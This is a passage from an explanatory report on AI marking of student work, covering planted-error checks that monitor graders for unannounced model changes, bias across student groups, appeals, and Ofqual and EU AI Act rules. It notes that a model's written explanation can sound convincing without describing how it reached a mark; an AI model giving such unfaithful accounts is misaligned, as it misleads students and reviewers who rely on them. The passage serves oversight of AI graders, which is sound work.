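A school can test a grader by mixing new, unlabelled submissions with planted errors into the normal marking queue. This tests the whole system as people use it, including any software that shortens the text or extracts the mark. It can also test the human reviewers. If a reviewer approves a high mark for an essay with an obvious planted error, they may have begun to trust the grader too much. The school has to keep these test submissions out of students' results and replace them if they leak.

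Williamson notes that companies may change their models without warning, so a school should fix the model version where the supplier allows it. It should also rerun the test after any change to the model, prompt or settings, even one that seems harmless. In one study that Williamson cites, reducing a setting that controls randomness made some models' marks more variable.

Regularly hiding test items among the submitted work can reveal a change to the grader that the supplier hasn't announced. Suppose a grader normally misses 20% of planted errors, and the school plants 20 errors each week. The school could stop automated marking whenever the grader misses 8 or more. An unchanged grader would miss that many by chance in about 3% of weeks. If an update raised the miss rate to 50%, the rule would detect it within a week 87% of the time. If the rate rose only to 30%, the chance would be 23%,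 so the school should also look at the total over several weeks.

A grader may do well on average and still mark some groups of students unfairly. Williamson describes a study in which GPT-4o predicted writers' ethnicity from their essays better than it predicted the essays' scores. An exam board should compare the average gap between AI and human marks across groups of students. It should repeat the check once students know that a machine marks their work, because they may change how they write to get higher marks.

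### Appeals

Students in England can challenge an exam mark and get a review. Ofqual's *Using AI in marking* (2026) warns that AI marking would make this harder, because the explanation for a mark may be unreliable or unavailable. Sir Ian Bauckham, Ofqual's chief regulator, told MPs in January 2026 that appeals would be "complex and difficult" to run if AI had been the primary marker, according to Sky News' *'Cause for anxiety' over AI being used by students to cheat* (2026).

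A model's written explanation can sound convincing without describing how the model reached the mark. The person who hears an appeal should therefore mark the work again from the mark scheme, and read the AI's comments only afterwards. The school should keep the submission, the model version, the prompt, the original output and any human changes, so it can check whether the same fault affected other students.

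Random checks are needed even when students can appeal, because a student has no reason to complain about a false claim that earned full marks. Successful appeals mostly reveal harsh marking, such as marks lost to a false alarm, so a low number of appeals is weak evidence about the miss rate.

### What Ofqual and the EU require

England's exams regulator, Ofqual, wrote to exam boards in September 2023 that using AI as the sole marker of students' work doesn't comply with its rules. In its policy on AI, Ofqual (2024) cites the need for human judgement and warns that bias, inaccuracy or a lack of transparency could make the marking unfair.

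Ofqual published a new version of the policy on July 16, 2026, but kept the same approach, according to the notice that BATOD reposted.

The rule covers qualifications that Ofqual regulates, such as GCSEs and A levels, but not ordinary homework or university degrees. Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work*, a notice from an awarding body, quotes Ofqual's definition of an assessor as "a person" who marks work or reviews the marking. Gateway Qualifications also applies the rule when a school or college does the marking.

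It is less clear how much a person has to do. Williamson calls this a key question for regulation, and it is not yet settled whether monitoring the statistics of AI marks would count as human review. Ofqual's rules also require marking to take account of all the admissible evidence in a student's answer. This is hard to show for an LLM, which might base its mark on only the first half of the answer. Planting errors in the second half of some answers would help to test whether it does.

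**European Union.** The EU's AI Act classes AI systems meant to evaluate learning outcomes, from school to university, as high-risk. Unlike Ofqual's rules, the Act doesn't ban AI from being the sole marker. The supplier of a high-risk system has to manage its risks, document how it works, keep logs and make sure it is appropriately accurate. The supplier also has to design the system so that people can oversee it and override its results. A school that uses the system has to assign this oversight to people with suitable training and authority. A tool that only checks a teacher's finished marks for anomalies may fall outside the high-risk category.

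These requirements don't apply yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but an amendment that took effect on July 27 delayed them, according to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. The new date for high-risk uses such as education is December 2, 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, and *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, from the law firm Cuatrecasas. Until then, a school that buys a marking system can't rely on the Act to make the supplier test it, so the school should ask for the miss and false-alarm rates or measure them itself.
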